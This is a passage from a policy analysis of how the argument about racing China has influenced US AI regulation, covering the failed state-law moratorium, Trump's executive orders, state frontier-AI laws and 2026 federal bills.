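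The winning side kept the goal of staying ahead. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* quotes Senator Maria Cantwell, who said the vote would let Congress work on a federal framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership." Cruz listed China among those who "hated the moratorium," along with Newsom and a teachers' union leader, but left out the Republican governors. Even if Chinese officials did dislike the measure, a senator couldn't tell from that whether it would weaken a law that protects children.

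### The patchwork argument, premise by premise

After the vote, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, told StateScoop that the United States was in a global race with countries like China and should not "shackle its AI companies with a patchwork of conflicting state regulations." His statement combines two ideas that people often treat as one. In full, the patchwork argument runs as follows:

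1. State AI laws differ, and a company that operates nationally has to obey all of them.
2. Obeying many different laws costs much more than obeying one.
3. The extra cost slows American developers enough to help China.
4. Congress should therefore stop states from enforcing their AI laws.

The first premise is true, although counts of state laws make the problem look bigger than it is for frontier developers. Reason counted nearly 100 state AI laws in force in July 2025 and nearly 1,000 proposals. Cantwell said states were fighting robocalls and deepfakes and setting safety rules for self-driving cars. A law against faking a candidate's voice, for example, hardly affects how long it takes to train a model.

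Whether the second premise is true depends on how the laws differ. If one state gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident and another gives them 72 hours, a company that always reports within 72 hours meets both deadlines. Following the strictest rule everywhere is often cheaper than tracking 50 different ones. That doesn't work when one state requires something that another forbids, or when two states define "incident" so differently that a company needs separate procedures. Michael Intrator of CoreWeave warned the Senate about the second problem, conflicting definitions.

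The same distinction affects the third premise. By Scott Alexander's rule of thumb, a law that takes 1 percent of a frontier developer's computing budget delays it by 1.6 to 3.2 days. If all 50 states passed such a law and each required entirely separate work, the delay would be 50 times as long, about 80 to 160 days, or roughly 38 to 75 percent of a seven-month lead. If one set of tests and one published policy satisfied every state, the delay would stay close to that of a single law. Supporters of preemption are right that 50 incompatible laws could affect the race, but they would have to show that the laws states are passing are incompatible.

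Even if the first three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a single strict federal law would also remove the cost of differing rules. Suppose a company spends $25 million a year complying with one good safety law, and differences between states add $10 million. A uniform federal law with the same duties would save the company $10 million. A moratorium with no federal law in its place would save it $35 million, but $25 million of that would come from no longer having to take precautions. To justify lifting that requirement, a legislator would also have to argue that even uniform rules help China, and complaints about differing state rules aren't evidence of that.

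A better argument for preemption doesn't involve China. When California regulates a model that people use in every state, its legislators make policy for Ohioans, who can't vote them out. Congress represents everyone, so it is the natural place to settle a national question. But this is a reason for Congress to pass a law of its own, not to forbid state laws without replacing them. It also leaves open whether states should be free to add protections if the federal law proves too weak.

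### Trump's order against state laws

Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by November 2025 Republican lawmakers were looking for another way to block state AI laws. After that attempt also failed, Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on December 11.

In the order, Trump said the country was in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI, and argued that American companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win it. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. He also directed agencies to use some federal broadband money as leverage against states with such laws, and asked for a proposal to Congress for a single "minimally burdensome" national framework.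 The proposal was to leave state child safety laws alone, which suggests he had learned from the moratorium's defeat.

Trump's decision is much stronger evidence of the argument's influence than the veto of SB 1047, because he wrote the argument into it. He also cited the burden of differing state laws on startups, and objected that some states would make developers build ideological bias into their models. Cruz had similarly complained about states that wanted to "mandate woke AI." An administration with those views might have opposed state laws even without a Chinese competitor, though probably with less urgency.

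The order had a limited effect on the law because a president can't repeal a state law. The Justice Department has to persuade a judge that a law is invalid, and until it does, companies have to obey that law.

### The state laws that passed anyway

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December, little more than a week after Trump's order, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. According to Capitol Releases, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote in an op-ed that summer that the three states had acted against potential catastrophic risks because Congress had not.

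California's law has been in force since January 2026 and gives large frontier developers 15 days to report serious incidents. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must report within 72 hours and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*). The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the Illinois law the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

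Cruz, Castro and Trump had warned that state AI laws would hurt the country in its race with China, but three of the most populous states passed them anyway. Each later law was stricter in some respects than the one before it. The second set a shorter reporting deadline, and the third required audits.

Lobbying did make New York's law milder. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation and prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul got the maximum fine cut to $1 million and the prohibition removed. When she signed the law, she presented it as building on California's and giving the leading technology states a common benchmark. Her explanation reflects the complaint about differing state rules more than the fear of China. It also weakens that complaint, because states that copy each other's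 laws make the rules more uniform without help from Congress.

The industry's largest election fund later spent heavily against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's co-author, but the law had already passed.

### The order that Trump postponed

The clearest case of influence began in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos model proved very good at finding weaknesses in software. *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chairman of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with bank executives to warn them. The White House then drafted an executive order on AI and cybersecurity and scheduled a signing ceremony for the afternoon of May 21.

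Most of the draft was about protecting the government's own computers. It also proposed a voluntary program in which developers could give federal agencies access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before release. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) examined a leaked copy and found that the draft expressly ruled out any mandatory license or approval. It argues that the federal government could hardly have written a milder measure on frontier AI.

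The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. He said the United States was leading China and everyone else, and that he didn't want to do anything that would get in the way of that lead.

Trump had heard the same argument in private. According to Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026), in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*, Sacks told him that companies were already cooperating, and that a federal review before release would slow innovation and harm the country in its race with China. Sacks had left his post as AI czar by then but still advised the president. White House officials had thought he supported the order, but one said that he "derailed it." On the evening before the ceremony he began to raise concerns,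 including that a voluntary review might become mandatory, and the next morning he called Trump without telling the staff.

The sources for this account are anonymous, and an official whose project had just collapsed had a motive to blame someone outside the building. Other reports differ about who else was involved. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) has Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk speaking with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, and Fortune (2026) describes their calls as part of a campaign to stop the order. Musk denied this. He wrote that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*

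There are at least two rival explanations. Nextgov/FCW's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) and Cai and colleagues both reported that several chief executives couldn't attend the ceremony at such short notice. That might explain a new date, but not why the White House then changed the text. The second explanation is harder to dismiss. One of Axios' sources said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation." If so, China may have been only his stated reason. But Trump could have had both reasons, and Sacks evidently expected the argument about China to persuade him, since Sacks used it in private.

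Trump signed a revised order on June 2, after a delay of 12 days. The main documented change in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* is that developers can give the government access for up to 30 days instead of 90. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with shortening the period, keeping the program voluntary when some officials wanted to make it mandatory, and limiting it to advanced models. The sentence that rules out licensing was already in the leaked draft, so it can't have resulted from the postponement.

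The new limit is a little less strict than it looks, because the 30 days end when a developer releases the model to "trusted partners," such as operators of critical infrastructure, not when the public gets it. If the public release comes a month later, the government will have had access for two months by then.

The race argument was a substantive objection to a 90-day review. Ninety days is more than 40 percent of a seven-month lead, and 30 days is about 14 percent. Industry officials had asked for 14 days, so the final period was a compromise. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, accept that a participating company would release its model later than one that didn't take part. They also cite a doubt that the government's testers could keep up, since developers had recently released six models in three months.

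The argument was much weaker as a reason to withhold the whole order. No company had to take part in the review, and strengthening the Treasury Department's defenses wouldn't have slowed any of them. Trump could have signed the sections on defenses on May 21 and kept negotiating over the review. He also didn't say how much delay he feared. OpenAI, which had as much to lose from a slow review as any company, had supported the order's general approach.

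Sacks warned that the voluntary federal review would help China, even though it was a single program and so created no patchwork of conflicting state rules. Anyone who opposes both state laws and a voluntary federal review because of China therefore needs the broader claim that even uniform rules help China.

### Federal bills in 2026

Some members of Congress agree that a patchwork of state AI laws is a problem and propose federal duties to replace it. In June 2026 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

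Obernolte and Trahan revised part of the draft and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. Its requirements include risk management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes the auditing of AI companies, called it the strongest AI safety proposal so far and praised its narrower preemption, according to Capitol Releases. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would still override state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. California's law protects whistleblowers, so a careless preemption clause could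 leave them worse off.

The bill's sponsors use the language of the race to argue for regulation. Obernolte said the bill would keep the United States "the global leader in AI." Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said both innovation and guardrails were necessary "to stay ahead of our adversaries." Trahan wrote in her op-ed that every day without a federal standard "puts us further behind." She offered no more evidence for this than companies usually do for the opposite claim. But the bill does address the complaint about differing rules, because it would replace them with a common set rather than simply remove them.

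In the Senate, Cruz has moved far from the moratorium. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September he was negotiating with Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill that would let the government block the release of an unsafe model. The bill would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and it would override state AI laws. Sixteen months earlier, Cruz had asked Sam Altman how much requiring government approval before release would harm the American position in the race.

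The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests, a question that has little to do with China. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of September and that it wasn't clear the senators could even introduce a bill before the election. Trump was another obstacle. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) noted that he remained opposed to regulation.

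Anthropic had been circulating its own bill, which Politico published on October 16. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reports that, under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In the plan that Stan describes, the government could block the model first, and the company could then challenge the decision in court. Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

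By early December Congress had passed none of these bills. Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on November 19, with the full text still to come, according to Targeted News Service. Democrats will control both chambers from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork to survive but thinks the new majorities could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight.

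### Where the argument has had the most effect

| Measure | Who invoked China or the race | Reason the decision makers gave | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | A website with funding from Andreessen Horowitz | A model's size is a poor guide to its danger | Newsom vetoed it |
| Ten-year moratorium (2025) | Cruz and Castro, in favor | Child safety, consumer protection and states' rights | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
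| Order against state laws (December 2025) | Trump, in favor | The race, differing state laws and ideological bias | Trump signed it, but state laws stayed in force |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 (2025–2026) | Cruz, Castro and Trump, against state laws in general | Catastrophic risks and the lack of a federal law | All three became law |
| Order on AI and cybersecurity (2026) | Sacks in private and Trump in public, against the first version | The American lead over China | Trump delayed it by 12 days and cut the review from 90 days to 30 |
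| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Its sponsors, in favor | No decision yet | Not passed by early December |

The race argument has mainly shaped federal executive action. Trump could sign an executive order alone, and he already believed that the country had to win the race, so Sacks could change the policy with a phone call. Passing a state law takes a majority of legislators, who have no responsibility for foreign policy and answer to people worried about their children or jobs.

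The argument's effect in Congress is harder to judge. It failed to get the moratorium passed, while the safety bills it might have been expected to block have stalled. But both results left the law unchanged, as usually happens in Congress, so an argument for doing nothing will often seem to succeed there, whatever its merits. The best evidence that the argument has delayed federal legislation is indirect. Trump opposes regulation partly because of China, and few Republicans want to pass a bill he might veto.

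Revisions have weakened both safety rules and attempts to override state laws. SB 53 was lighter than SB 1047, and the RAISE Act and the order that Trump signed in June both became lighter before they were final. The proposed moratorium on state laws shrank from ten years to five, and the FRONTIER Act was more modest than the Great American AI Act. In most of these cases, the sponsors gave way to whoever could block them. Only the change to Trump's order has a documented connection to fear of China.

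None of this includes the bills that nobody introduced. If Marc Andreessen is right that policymakers drop their support for regulation when he brings up China, the argument has much of its effect before there is any bill to vote on.
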